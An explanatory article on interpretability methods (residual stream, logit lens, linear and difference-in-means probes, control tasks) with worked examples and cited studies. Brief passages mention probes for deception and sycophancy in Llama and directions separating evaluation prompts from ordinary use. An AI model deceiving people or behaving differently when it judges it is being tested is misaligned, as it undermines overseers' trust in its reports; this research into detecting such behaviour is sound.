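# Linear probes, description-length probes and the logit lens: measuring when an answer forms inside a neural network

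## What a layer-by-layer readout measures

A transformer language model turns text into vectors, passes them through a stack of layers, and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. Anyone with the model's weights can record the intermediate vectors, called activations. A readout is any method that maps an activation to something a person can score, either a label, such as the name of a capital city, or a probability distribution over tokens. Repeating the readout at every layer gives a curve over depth, and researchers use these curves to argue about when an answer forms inside the network.

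The oldest readouts are small classifiers that researchers train on the activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, places the peak of that work between 2016 and 2019, when it mostly concerned grammar and sentence structure. In 2020 a pseudonymous writer, nostalgebraist, instead decoded intermediate layers with the model's own output machinery. The two kinds of readout can give different results for the same layer without either being wrong, because they measure different things.

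### The residual stream

Most current language models are decoder-only transformers, which predict the next token at each position from the tokens up to that point. The model first looks up each token's embedding, a learned vector of $d$ numbers. Some models also add a vector for the token's position. For Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model from Meta, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists $d = 4{,}096$ and 32 layers.

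From there on, every position carries a running total of the same width $d$, and each layer adds two vectors to it. One comes from the attention heads, which work in parallel and bring in information from other positions. The other comes from the MLP, a small feed-forward network that handles each position separately. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, named the running total the residual stream. Write $h_0$ for the embedding and $h_\ell$ for the stream after layer $\ell$. One layer then does this:

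$$a_\ell = \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(\mathrm{Norm}(h_{\ell-1})), \qquad m_\ell = \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(\mathrm{Norm}(h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell)), \qquad h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + m_\ell$$

(The notation hides the fact that attention also takes in the vectors at earlier positions. Norm is a rescaling step, explained below.) The attention output $a_\ell$ is itself a sum with one term $a_{\ell,r}$ per head. Textbooks usually present it as a concatenation of the heads' results followed by one large matrix, but Elhage and colleagues show that the two descriptions are equivalent. Unrolling the recursion over all $L$ layers, with $R$ heads in each, gives

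$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\Big(\sum_{r=1}^{R} a_{\ell,r} + m_\ell\Big)$$

This decomposition is exact. In a 24-layer model with 16 heads per layer, the last vector is a sum of $1 + 24 \times 17 = 409$ vectors (plus any constant bias terms), each from a known component of the model.

The identity depends on where the model normalises. It holds for the "pre-norm" design above, which normalises each block's input and which the textbook chapter *Transformers* describes as the most common current architecture. It fails for the original 2017 transformer, which normalised after each addition and so rescaled everything already in the stream. A few recent models, including OLMo 2, normalise a block's output before adding it. The identity still holds for these models, with the normalised outputs as the terms of the sum.

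A vector added to the stream stays in the total until a later component adds a vector that cancels it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of heads and MLP neurons that do this. A readout may therefore find an answer at layer 12 and lose it at layer 15, which doesn't by itself indicate a bug. The stream's individual coordinates also have no special status, because one could rotate the whole space, rotate every matrix that touches it to match, and get the same model. Coordinate 217 of $h_\ell$ means little by itself, so readouts look at directions, which are weighted combinations of all the coordinates.

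### From the last vector to probabilities

As the layers keep adding vectors, the stream tends to get longer. *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2024) gives this growth as the reason why models need a normalisation step. There are two common versions. LayerNorm subtracts the mean $\mu$ of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$, and applies a learned gain $\gamma$ and offset $\beta$ to each coordinate. RMSNorm, which Llama and many other recent models use, skips the mean and the offset:

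$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta, \qquad \mathrm{RMSNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_i x_i^2}}$$

With a gain of 1, RMSNorm turns the vector (7, 1) into (1.4, 0.2), since the root mean square of 7 and 1 is 5. It turns (14, 2) into the same vector. Because RMSNorm discards the vector's overall length, the effect of an addition depends on its size relative to the rest of the residual stream. An addition of fixed size has less effect at layer 20 than at layer 2 because the stream has grown.

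*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) measured these relative sizes in Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model, and found a sharp drop near the middle of the network. After that, all but the last few layers change the stream much less. This is a reason to expect the stream to change unevenly with depth, but the later layers can still be important, because a small change in a direction that the output depends on can decide the answer.

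After the last layer, the model normalises once more and multiplies by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row per vocabulary token. Each token's score, its logit, is the dot product of its row with the normalised vector. The softmax then exponentiates the logits and divides by their sum:

$$z = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_L), \qquad p_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

From here on, a recurring example uses the prompt "The capital of France is" and a hypothetical model with 24 layers, the same depth as Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B in the tables of *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026). Each readout is taken at the position of the last token, "is". The model's vocabulary has only three candidate tokens, while real vocabularies have tens of thousands or more. The numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

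| Token | Logit | Exponential of logit | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 2.77 | 16 | 0.80 |
| London | 1.10 | 3 | 0.15 |
| Rome | 0.00 | 1 | 0.05 |

Adding 5 to all three logits would not change the probabilities, because only the differences between logits matter. Doubling all three would keep their order but raise the probability of Paris from 0.80 to 0.96. Any readout that reports probabilities should therefore include the final normalisation, because otherwise the length of the intermediate vector would affect how confident the prediction looks.

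### Entropy, cross-entropy and KL divergence

Readouts are scored mainly with three quantities, all given here in bits (base-2 logarithms). Most deep-learning libraries use natural logarithms and return nats; dividing by 0.693 converts nats to bits.

Entropy measures how spread out a single distribution is:

$$H(p) = -\sum_v p_v \log_2 p_v$$

The final distribution in the example has an entropy of 0.88 bits, compared with 1.58 bits for an even three-way split and 0 bits for complete certainty.

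Cross-entropy measures the average cost of using a distribution $q$ to predict outcomes that actually follow $p$:

$$H(p, q) = -\sum_v p_v \log_2 q_v$$

Suppose a readout at some middle layer gives $q$ = (0.50, 0.25, 0.25) for Paris, London and Rome. Its cross-entropy against the final distribution is $0.80 \times 1 + 0.15 \times 2 + 0.05 \times 2 = 1.20$ bits. When one label is known to be correct, the cross-entropy is $-\log_2$ of the probability that $q$ assigns to that label. A classifier that assigns it 0.50 has a cross-entropy of 1 bit, and one that assigns it 0.05 has a cross-entropy of 4.32 bits.

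The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the part of the cross-entropy that comes from $q$ being different from $p$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p_v \log_2 \frac{p_v}{q_v} = H(p, q) - H(p)$$

For the same middle layer, the KL divergence is $1.20 - 0.88 = 0.32$ bits, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Putting $q$ first gives 0.43 bits for the same pair, so two analyses that order the arguments differently will produce different curves from the same data. From here on, this report puts the model's final distribution first.

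A layer's readout can have low entropy and still disagree with the model's final output. Suppose a layer swaps the final probabilities of Paris and Rome, giving Paris 0.05, London 0.15 and Rome 0.80. Its entropy is 0.88 bits, the same as that of the final distribution, but its KL divergence is 3.00 bits because it puts most of its probability on the wrong city. KL divergence doesn't measure whether an answer is correct, since it compares a layer with the model's output and not with the truth. If the model were going to answer "London", which is also wrong, the divergence would still fall to zero as the readouts converged on London.

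### Four questions about the same layer

Claims that an answer "is there" at layer 14 can mean at least four things, and each needs its own instrument:

1. Can someone recover the label from this layer? A linear probe tests this: a researcher trains a linear classifier to predict the label from recorded activations.
2. Is the answer already in the form that the output layer reads? The logit lens tests this by applying the final normalisation and $W_U$ to $h_\ell$ in place of $h_L$.
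3. Which component wrote it? Direct logit attribution splits the answer's logit into the amounts that each head and each MLP contributed.
4. Does the model use it? Interventions test this, for example by patching, which replaces an activation with one from another run and records what happens to the output.

Finding that a layer contains the information needed for an answer tells us little, because every layer contains it. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026) proves by a short induction that the residual streams at all positions, taken together at any one layer, fully determine the model's output distribution. This is true even at layer 0, where the streams encode the token "France" from the prompt and the model's weights supply the rest. Depth changes where the information is and how much computation it takes to extract it.

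The position of the information matters because most readouts look at only one position. At layer 0, the vector at "is" is the embedding of "is" (plus a position vector in some models). This vector is the same whether the prompt names France, Italy or Japan, so no classifier can do better than guessing. Once an attention head has copied information about France into that position, a linear classifier may succeed. It may also fail because the information is in a form that no linear map can extract, so a low probe score doesn't show that the information is absent.

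A label can also be easy to recover from a layer even when the output layer doesn't read it. Elhage and colleagues used principal component analysis on token embeddings and unembeddings and found that in wide models both are concentrated in a fairly small fraction of the stream's dimensions, which leaves the other dimensions free to carry information between layers. A probe can detect that information, but the logit lens mostly can't, because it reads only the directions in $W_U$. The lens assumes that all layers use the same coordinates, and *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 study of models including Anthropic's Claude, attributes the lens's uninterpretable results in early layers to this assumption.

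Success with the logit lens at a layer does imply that a linear probe can succeed there. With RMSNorm, normalising multiplies all the logits at a position by the same positive factor, so it can't change which one is largest. The lens's top token is therefore the output of a linear classifier on $h_\ell$, whose weights come from $W_U$ and the gain $\gamma$. If the lens reliably ranks the right capital first across countries, a linear classifier that recovers the capital exists, even if training a probe doesn't find it. So if a probe fails at a layer where the lens reliably succeeds, the first thing to suspect is a problem with the probe, such as too little data, too much regularisation or a mistake in the labels.

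Neither readout identifies which component produced the answer. Both work on $h_\ell$, the sum of everything written so far, so a jump in the curve at one layer doesn't establish that the layer retrieved the answer. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, give the example of a token such as Paris that rises from rank 100 to rank 1 at layer 14, and take this to suggest that the heads or the MLP of layer 14 are responsible for retrieving the fact. They may be, but layer 14 might instead have converted something that layer 9 retrieved into the form that $W_U$ reads, or cancelled a competing token's logit without adding anything to the logit for Paris. Splitting the logit by component distinguishes the last case from the other two, but not retrieval from conversion, because it counts only what each component contributes directly to the logit.

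The remaining question is whether the model uses the information a probe finds. Barez and colleagues point out that a representation can contain information that no later computation accesses, such as leftovers from earlier processing. In the running example, an early head could copy the identity of the country into the position of "is", so that by layer 10 a probe there predicts the capital almost every time. The model could instead get its answer at layer 16, where another head fetches it directly from the position of "France" and writes it in output form. The lens, nearly flat until then, would now rank Paris first, and attribution would attribute the answer to the layer-16 head. Replacing the layer-10 vector at "is" with the one from a run on "The capital of Italy is" would change the probe's prediction to Rome, but the model would still answer Paris.

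## Training a linear probe at each layer

Fitting a linear probe takes a few lines of code. Most mistakes come from how researchers choose labels, split the data, and select which layer's score to report.

### Choosing the label, the position and the vector

Every prompt needs a label, which can describe the text (the correct capital) or the model's behaviour (the capital the model goes on to name). The two labels differ on prompts the model gets wrong, so they produce different probes and support different claims.

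The running example also contains a trap. Each country has one capital, so the label "Paris" is also the label "France". A probe with the classes Paris, London and Rome can score perfectly as soon as the country's identity reaches the last position, whether or not the model has retrieved a capital. One way out is to train the probe to separate true statements from false ones. If the data pairs both France and Italy with both Paris and Rome, each country and each city appears equally often under both labels, so no single word predicts the label. (This probe detects when the model has compared the city with the country, which isn't quite the same event as recalling the capital.)

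The next choice is the token position. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) probed true and false statements in LLaMA-2, a family of open models. They used patching to find which positions affected the model's true-or-false answer, and chose the full stop at the end of the statement. Activations at the last word sometimes clustered by that word, so statements ending in "China" grouped together whether or not they were true. Probes that predict something about text the model hasn't written yet usually read the last token of the prompt. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) searches over the positions after the instruction, training a separate probe for each pair of layer and position.

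If the property belongs to a whole passage, the researcher must combine several positions. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) compared the last token, an average over tokens and a learned weighting on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The best option depended on the behaviour and the data. They also had to choose which tokens to leave out. Their deception prompts began with an instruction to be honest or deceptive, which would have revealed the label, so they probed only the reply. In another data set, 53% of the tokens in a training example were chat formatting, which was identical in both classes and diluted the average.

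Most studies take $h_\ell$, the residual stream after the whole block. A probe on $h_\ell$ tests whether the label is recoverable from everything written up to layer $\ell$, while a probe on $a_\ell$ or $m_\ell$ tests only what the attention heads or the MLP wrote at that layer. The software's layer numbering is worth checking because index 0 is often the embedding. Some libraries also apply the final normalisation to the last vector they return, which can put an artificial step at the end of the curve.

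### Collecting the activations and fitting the probe

One pass over the data with the model frozen is enough to collect the activations of every layer. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, recommended saving these activations to disk. They could process about 100 images per second through their model but read about 6,000 per second from the drive.

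The next step is to standardise each coordinate, with means and standard deviations from the training examples only:

$$\tilde h_\ell = \frac{h_\ell - \mu_\ell^{\text{train}}}{\sigma_\ell^{\text{train}}}$$

Standardisation matters because the fit penalises large weights. Residual stream vectors tend to get longer with depth, and a longer vector needs smaller weights to produce the same score. Without standardisation, the same penalty would have less effect at layer 20 than at layer 2, which could cause some of the rise in the curve.

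For $K$ classes, the probe at layer $\ell$ has a $K \times d$ weight matrix $W_\ell$ and a bias $b_\ell$. It gives each example $i$ a distribution over the classes, and training minimises the average cross-entropy plus the penalty:

$$q_i = \mathrm{softmax}(W_\ell \tilde h_{\ell,i} + b_\ell), \qquad \mathcal{L}_\ell = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log q_{i,y_i} + \lambda \lVert W_\ell \rVert^2$$

Here $y_i$ is the correct class. With two classes this is ordinary logistic regression. Alain and Bengio, whose version had no penalty term, pointed out that the problem is convex, so the optimiser can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. If both fits have converged, a difference between two layers' results therefore reflects the activations and the data.

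Choosing the penalty strength $\lambda$ requires a development set separate from the training and test examples. Scikit-learn uses an inverse parameter, $C$, so a smaller $C$ means a stronger penalty. A typical search tries values of $C$ from 0.001 to 10 in powers of ten. If the best value is at either end of this range, the search should extend further in that direction.

### Scoring the probe and drawing the curve

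Accuracy and cross-entropy on held-out data can give quite different impressions of a probe. Suppose a probe that chooses among three capitals assigns probabilities of 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.05 to the correct city on four test prompts. Its accuracy is 75%, but its average cross-entropy is 1.38 bits, not much better than the 1.58 bits it would get by assigning each city equal probability. The one confident mistake accounts for 4.32 of the total 5.53 bits.

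For two classes, most recent papers report the AUC (also written AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with 0.5 being chance. The AUC needs no threshold, which helps when the scores shift between data sets, but it doesn't measure whether the predicted probabilities are accurate. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, trained probes to separate correct from incorrect medical answers. The probes ranked answers fairly well, but their raw probabilities were badly calibrated.

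Each score also needs an uncertainty interval. A researcher can repeat the whole procedure over many random splits, or can bootstrap by redrawing the test items with replacement perhaps 1,000 times and taking the middle 95% of the resulting scores. Repeated splits reuse the same items, so the interval around their average mostly shows how much the result depends on the split, and it is too narrow as an estimate of scores on new items.

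The plot has depth on the horizontal axis and the held-out score, with its interval, on the vertical axis. It should include at least two reference lines, one for the score from always guessing the most common class and one for the score of a classifier that sees only the text.

### The first layer curves

Alain and Bengio introduced the method on image classifiers, and compared probes to thermometers placed throughout the network. In ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, the probe's error was 0.99 on the raw image, 0.94 after the first residual block, 0.51 after the thirteenth and 0.31 after the sixteenth and last. The fall was almost perfectly steady. No layer can add information about the image that the previous layer lacked, so the falling error shows that the layers gradually put the information into a form a linear classifier can use.

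"Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes" also reports results for a small digit-recognition network before any training. The probes' error still fell from 8% to 2% as the image passed through layers of random weights. Probe error that falls with depth is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned anything about the label, and it is useful to compare it with the error from an untrained copy.

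The steady improvement doesn't necessarily generalize to other networks. Those networks ended in a linear classifier for the same classes that the probes predicted, so training pushed the features toward making those classes easy to read linearly. Training a language model doesn't similarly push it to make an arbitrary label, such as the grammatical number of a noun, easier to read at each successive layer.

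### Logistic regression or a difference in means

With two classes there is a simpler probe that needs no optimiser. Its direction is the mean activation of the positive examples minus the mean of the negative ones, and an example's score is its dot product with that direction:

$$\theta = \mu^+ - \mu^-, \qquad s(h) = \theta^\top h$$

Marks and Tegmark proposed using the difference in means as a probe because logistic regression can miss the direction that encodes a feature. In a two-dimensional version of their argument, truth adds $+1$ or $-1$ along $(1, 0)$, and a second feature, such as topic, independently adds $+2$ or $-2$ along $(1, 1)$. The difference in means is $(2, 0)$, which lies along the truth direction. Logistic regression with little or no penalty tends toward the separator with the widest margin, whose normal here points along $(1, -1)$.

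| Statement | Activation | Score along (2, 0) | Score along (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, topic A | (3, 2) | 6 | 1 |
| True, topic B | (−1, −2) | −2 | 1 |
| False, topic A | (1, 2) | 2 | −1 |
| False, topic B | (−3, −2) | −6 | −1 |

Logistic regression separates the classes perfectly because its direction cancels the topic. The difference in means classifies only two of the four statements correctly with a threshold at zero, but it points along the truth direction. Adding $(2, 0)$ to the false statement about topic A gives $(3, 2)$, the true statement about the same topic. Adding $(1, -1)$ instead gives $(2, 1)$, which also changes the strength of the topic.

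The two methods are closely related. Linear discriminant analysis uses the corrected direction $\Sigma^{-1}\theta$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance within the classes. Marks and Tegmark prove that this direction coincides with the logistic-regression direction given unlimited data and equal covariance in both classes. They used the corrected direction for test data from the training distribution and the plain difference in means everywhere else. As the penalty $\lambda$ grows, the logistic weights shrink and turn toward the difference in means of the standardised activations.

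Logistic regression and the difference in means often score similarly. Marks and Tegmark found that both probes had similar accuracy on new data sets in the larger LLaMA-2 models, though the difference in means did worse in the smallest model. In their interventions, the difference in means usually changed the model's output more. Mishra and colleagues found that the two matched on medical questions in four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Bajwa and Poesio compared them on three behaviours in one model. For deception and high-stakes situations, logistic regression was better for detection, and the difference in means was better for steering (adding the direction to the activations to change the output). The pattern reversed for sycophancy, partly because of how the data was built.

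For a layer curve, logistic regression is the better default because the aim is to measure how well any linear classifier can recover the label. The difference in means is preferable when there are few examples, when there isn't enough data to tune a penalty, or when the direction will be used in an intervention. If the two methods disagree sharply at a layer, there is probably another feature varying along with the activations that is worth identifying.

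### Correctness of code that the model has not written yet

*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) applied the procedure to Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open model with 36 layers and $d = 2{,}560$. For each of 444 programming tasks from LiveCodeBench, Di Cicco saved the activation at the last prompt token and then let the model write a program. The label was whether this first attempt passed the task's tests, and 178 of the 444 did.

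For each fit, Di Cicco standardised the activations, kept the principal components that covered 95% of the variance, and trained a logistic regression with the squared (L2) penalty described above. Di Cicco repeated this over 50 random splits, with 80% of the tasks for training and 20% for testing, and chose the layer and $C$ together by five-fold cross-validation on only the training tasks in each split.

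| Input to the classifier | Mean test AUC |
|---|---|
| Activations | 0.881 ± 0.008 |
| Activations with the linear effect of prompt length removed | 0.842 ± 0.010 |
| Prompt length alone | 0.657 ± 0.014 |

To remove the effect of length, Di Cicco used the training data to regress each coordinate on the number of prompt tokens, then subtracted the prediction. Three nonlinear models given only length did no better than logistic regression, so the gap between 0.842 and 0.657 isn't due to a weak baseline.

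The ± values cover variation across splits of the same 444 tasks. For new tasks, a standard approximation for the sampling error of an AUC gives about ±0.035, based on 178 passes and 266 failures. The result is still far above the baseline with this error.

It's less clear what the probe detects. LiveCodeBench mixes easy, medium and hard problems, and Di Cicco did not control for difficulty, so the probe may be detecting hard problems. That would still be useful for predicting failures, but it's a weaker claim than saying the model has information about the program it will write. Each attempt was also limited to 1,024 new tokens, so some may have failed because they ran out of room. In that case, part of the signal would be the expected length of the answer.

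The study also doesn't show when the signal appears, because Di Cicco saved only layers 29 to 36, citing the old result that separability rises with depth. The cross-validated AUC stayed between 0.873 and 0.878 across these layers, so the signal is present by layer 29 and might be present much earlier.

### How much output remains

Probes can recover output length from the same position. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) trained probes on seven data sets and three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The target is a number, so each probe has a single linear output and a squared-error loss in place of the softmax and cross-entropy. They scored the probes by mean absolute error in tokens.

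One probe predicted the answer's total length from the last prompt token. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, its error for Llama-3.1-8B was 42.3 tokens, against 58.7 for always guessing the median. A regression on the prompt's length and words had an error of 50.5 tokens, which is about half the probe's improvement over the median guess. Some of the probe's error is unavoidable because the model samples its answers at random. Across ten answers to the same prompt, lengths differed from their typical value by 30 to 35 tokens on average.

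A second probe predicted, at each position in the answer, how many tokens were left. Its error on the same data was 36.6 tokens, compared with 44.0 when the estimate from the end of the prompt was simply reduced by one for each token generated. So the later activations contained information that a linear probe did not recover from the prompt's last activation.

The main probes took the activations of all layers joined into one vector, so they can't show at which layer the information appears. To find out, Merzouk and colleagues trained a separate probe at every layer of Qwen3-4B on GSM8K. The error was high in the early layers, fell mostly in the middle third of the network, and levelled off at around 80 tokens in the upper third. At layer 0, where the probe's only input is the current token's embedding, its error was far higher than the all-layer probe's, so the identity of the token doesn't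 explain the result.

No single-layer probe matched the all-layer probe. One possible reason is that a linear probe on all the layers can subtract $h_{\ell-1}$ from $h_\ell$ to recover what each layer added, including content that later layers cancel. Another is that it has many times more weights. Either way, the score of a probe trained on several layers together shouldn't be plotted at the depth of the last one.

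The estimate also rose by 73 tokens on average when Qwen3-4B wrote "Wait", which usually meant it was about to reconsider. Merzouk and colleagues note that the probe may simply have given that word a large weight, because long continuations tend to follow it.

### Practical errors and their symptoms

Near-duplicates are the easiest problem to miss. If a data set contains several phrasings of each question, a random split puts some in the training set and others in the test set, and the probe can succeed by recognising the question. Mishra and colleagues had 500 exam questions, each in four writing styles and with both a right and a wrong answer. They kept the right and wrong versions of a question on the same side of the split, and tested all four styles on the same held-out questions. Their bootstrap also resampled whole questions, because treating related items as independent makes the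 confidence interval too narrow. Leakage shows up as a lower score when the data are split by question instead of by row. The drop can be small. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, found 5 repeats among 400 items, and grouping them lowered a text classifier's AUC only from 0.994 to 0.993.

That classifier illustrates a worse problem, which is that a probe can score well by detecting surface cues in the text. The 400 prompts were a standard test for whether models can tell an evaluation from ordinary use. The "evaluation" prompts were synthetic multiple-choice questions and the others were real user requests, so a classifier that only counted words reached an AUC of 0.993 without any language model. When a text-only baseline does this well, a high probe score is weak evidence about the model. A high score at layer 0 is another warning sign. Shuffling the labels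 doesn't catch the problem, because it also breaks the link between the label and the surface cue. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026), which probes for reasoning and memorisation, therefore uses both a shuffled-label probe, which scored near chance, and a small set of examples matched for length.

A third error comes from having more dimensions than examples. Di Cicco's training portions had about 355 tasks and 2,560 coordinates. With that ratio, a linear classifier can almost always fit the training labels perfectly, even if they are random, so training accuracy is uninformative. Signs of the problem are a large gap between training and test scores, and test scores that vary widely between splits. A stronger penalty, fewer principal components or more data will help. Di Cicco's search most often chose $C = 0.001$, the strongest penalty available, so a stronger one might have worked better.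 Di Cicco also wanted to find a direction for successful repairs of failed programs, but had only 14 successful first repairs and made no claim about one. Control tasks, covered in the next section, measure how much a probe can memorise.

Choosing the best layer on the test set inflates the score even when every probe is useless. With 400 balanced test items, the AUC of a useless probe has a standard error of about 0.03, so the best of 24 independent useless probes would average about 0.56. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the real inflation is usually smaller, but not zero. Mishra and colleagues reported the best test-set layer for each writing style, then used the best layer for textbook questions on other exam collections. Only their reference score on the textbook questions therefore benefited from selection, which may slightly exaggerate the drop to the other collections.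 Noël rebuilt an earlier study's directions with scrambled labels and chose the best layer in the same way, and these directions reached 70% to 116% of the published scores.

The peak's location is even less stable than its height. When Noël resampled the items, the best layer typically moved across 26% of the network's depth, and at worst across 83%. The curve is often nearly flat at the top, so a range of layers within the interval describes the result more accurately than a single layer.

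A direction can depend on the wording of the prompts that produced it. Noël wrote six ways to present a task as an evaluation and six ways to present it as ordinary use, then took the difference in means for all 36 combinations, keeping the task text identical. Two directions from the same wording but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995. With different wordings, the similarity fell to 0.37. Across four sizes of the Qwen2.5 model, the correlation between score and model size was +0.94 with one description of ordinary use and −0.82 with another, even though the description of an evaluation was the same.

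Two quite different directions can classify the same examples well, so a small cosine doesn't prove that a probe will fail on new wording. Testing the probe on new wording is a more direct check. In the medical study, probes trained on textbook prose lost about 0.10 AUC on other writing styles and 0.21 on one of the other exam collections. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) likewise places the same statements under several instructions, from no instruction to a question about whether the statement is true. Noël estimates that comparing models requires about nine wordings, even under generous assumptions, and recommends publishing the score for each. Adding more test items under a single wording doesn't solve the problem, because most of the disagreement comes from models responding differently to the same wording.

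## Checking what a probe score shows

A probe can score well on held-out examples because the activations already encode the label in a simple form. It can also score well if they encode something more basic, such as which word is at that position, and the probe has learned from its training labels how to map that to the answer. In part-of-speech tagging, for instance, most English words nearly always take the same tag. A probe that identifies the word and stores its usual tag will get most test tokens right, even if the network has computed nothing about grammar.

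### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can memorise by training it on labels that depend only on the identity of the word. For part-of-speech tagging, the procedure is:

1. List every distinct word (each one is a word type) in the corpus.
2. Draw a random tag for each word type from the 45 real tags, in proportion to how often each tag occurs.
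3. Give every occurrence of the word that tag, regardless of the sentence. If "love" draws the tag for numbers, it keeps that tag throughout the training and test data.
4. Train a probe with the same architecture and settings on the new labels, and test it on held-out sentences.
5. Subtract the control accuracy from the real one:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control}}$$

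A probe can do well on the control task by memorising each word's tag, because the random tag is the same in the training and test data. The highest possible control accuracy is the share of test tokens whose word also appears in training, plus the share guessed correctly by chance among the rest.

Hewitt and Liang ran this on ELMo, a 2018 language model with two recurrent layers in place of a transformer. On its first layer they found these accuracies, in percent:

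| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, weight matrix of rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large MLP beats the linear probe by 0.1 points on real tags and by 21.6 points on random tags, so its advantage on real tags isn't evidence that ELMo encodes grammar nonlinearly. Linear probes memorise too, since their 71.2% accuracy on random tags is far above chance. Dropout, then the most popular way to regularise a probe, didn't reliably help.

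Low selectivity isn't always a reason to reject a probe. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to find each word's parent in the sentence's grammatical tree. Even after they tuned the probes for selectivity, an MLP with two hidden layers was still more accurate than the simpler probe (92.8% against 91.0%), though an MLP with one hidden layer was slightly less accurate (90.5%). They concluded that some of the information about trees was in a form that the simpler probe couldn't extract.

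For other data, the random label should depend on whatever the probe might memorise. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether patching in an activation from a chain of reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often for early positions, so a probe could score well by detecting the position. One control gives all activations at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels within each position. All 50 probes in the main results had positive selectivity against the shuffled labels, with an average AUC difference of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so the probes detect more than position.

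Shuffling labels across whole examples tests whether position alone explains a probe's score. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), control probes trained on label sequences from the wrong inputs scored 0.242 on a bracket-matching task, exactly the score expected from position alone, while real probes reached 1.000. This rules out position as the explanation. The test doesn't measure memorisation, because learning the label shuffled onto one input doesn't help a probe predict the label of a new one.

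A control task would not work in the running example. The real label depends only on the country, and so would a control label that assigns each country a random city. A probe that can identify the country will learn both tasks, so selectivity will be near zero whether or not the model has retrieved the capital. The balanced true-or-false data from the previous section avoids this problem.

A probe can have high selectivity for a property that is plain from the text. A word-counting classifier could identify the evaluation prompts mentioned earlier with an AUC of 0.993, and a probe that picks up the same cues would do well on the real labels and badly on random ones. Barez and colleagues therefore seem to go too far when they write that high selectivity indicates a representation that genuinely encodes the property.

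Control accuracy also depends on more than the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that obtains labels by prompting the model instead of training a classifier on its activations. The method scored 74.48% on random tags, which made it the worst of the probes compared by the selectivity criterion, although other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper's explanation is that the representation still contributes when the labels are random, because it supplies the word identities that the control task needs.

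### Untrained models, embeddings and surface differences

Hewitt and Liang's comparison with an untrained network shows why one baseline is rarely enough. They fed ELMo's trained word embeddings through recurrent layers with random weights, and got the following accuracies with a linear probe (the control column is the difference of the other two):

| Representation | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
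|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained layers | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

A probe on ELMo's second layer is barely more accurate than one on a layer with random weights. But word identity is harder to recover from the second layer, so Hewitt and Liang hypothesize that a probe there must rely more on what the network has computed about grammar. Their results don't establish this, because nearly all of the difference in selectivity comes from accuracy on the control task.

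Two versions of this baseline are useful for a transformer. One randomises every weight, and the other keeps the trained embeddings and randomises the layers above them. The second isolates what training added to those layers. Both need several random seeds, because a probe can score unusually high or low on a single random network.

A probe on the embedding layer gives the score that token identity alone can achieve. This baseline is too weak at the last token of the running example, because that token is always "is" and its embedding never changes. A fairer baseline uses the embeddings of the tokens that carry the content, here the country and any city in the statement, or the average embedding over the prompt.

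When the classes come from different collections of text, a probe may be detecting surface differences between them, so those differences need their own classifier as a control. In *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) studied probes for benchmark contamination, which try to separate test items that a model saw in training from items it didn't. If the unseen items are newer, they also differ in topic and style. Braun therefore requires two controls: a task with random labels, and the strongest classifier that one can build from the surface difference between the sets. An earlier contamination probe that Braun reviews had an AUC of 69.8% on a data set split by date, but at most 54.0% when both sets of items came from the same source. These results came from different models, so the comparison is loose.

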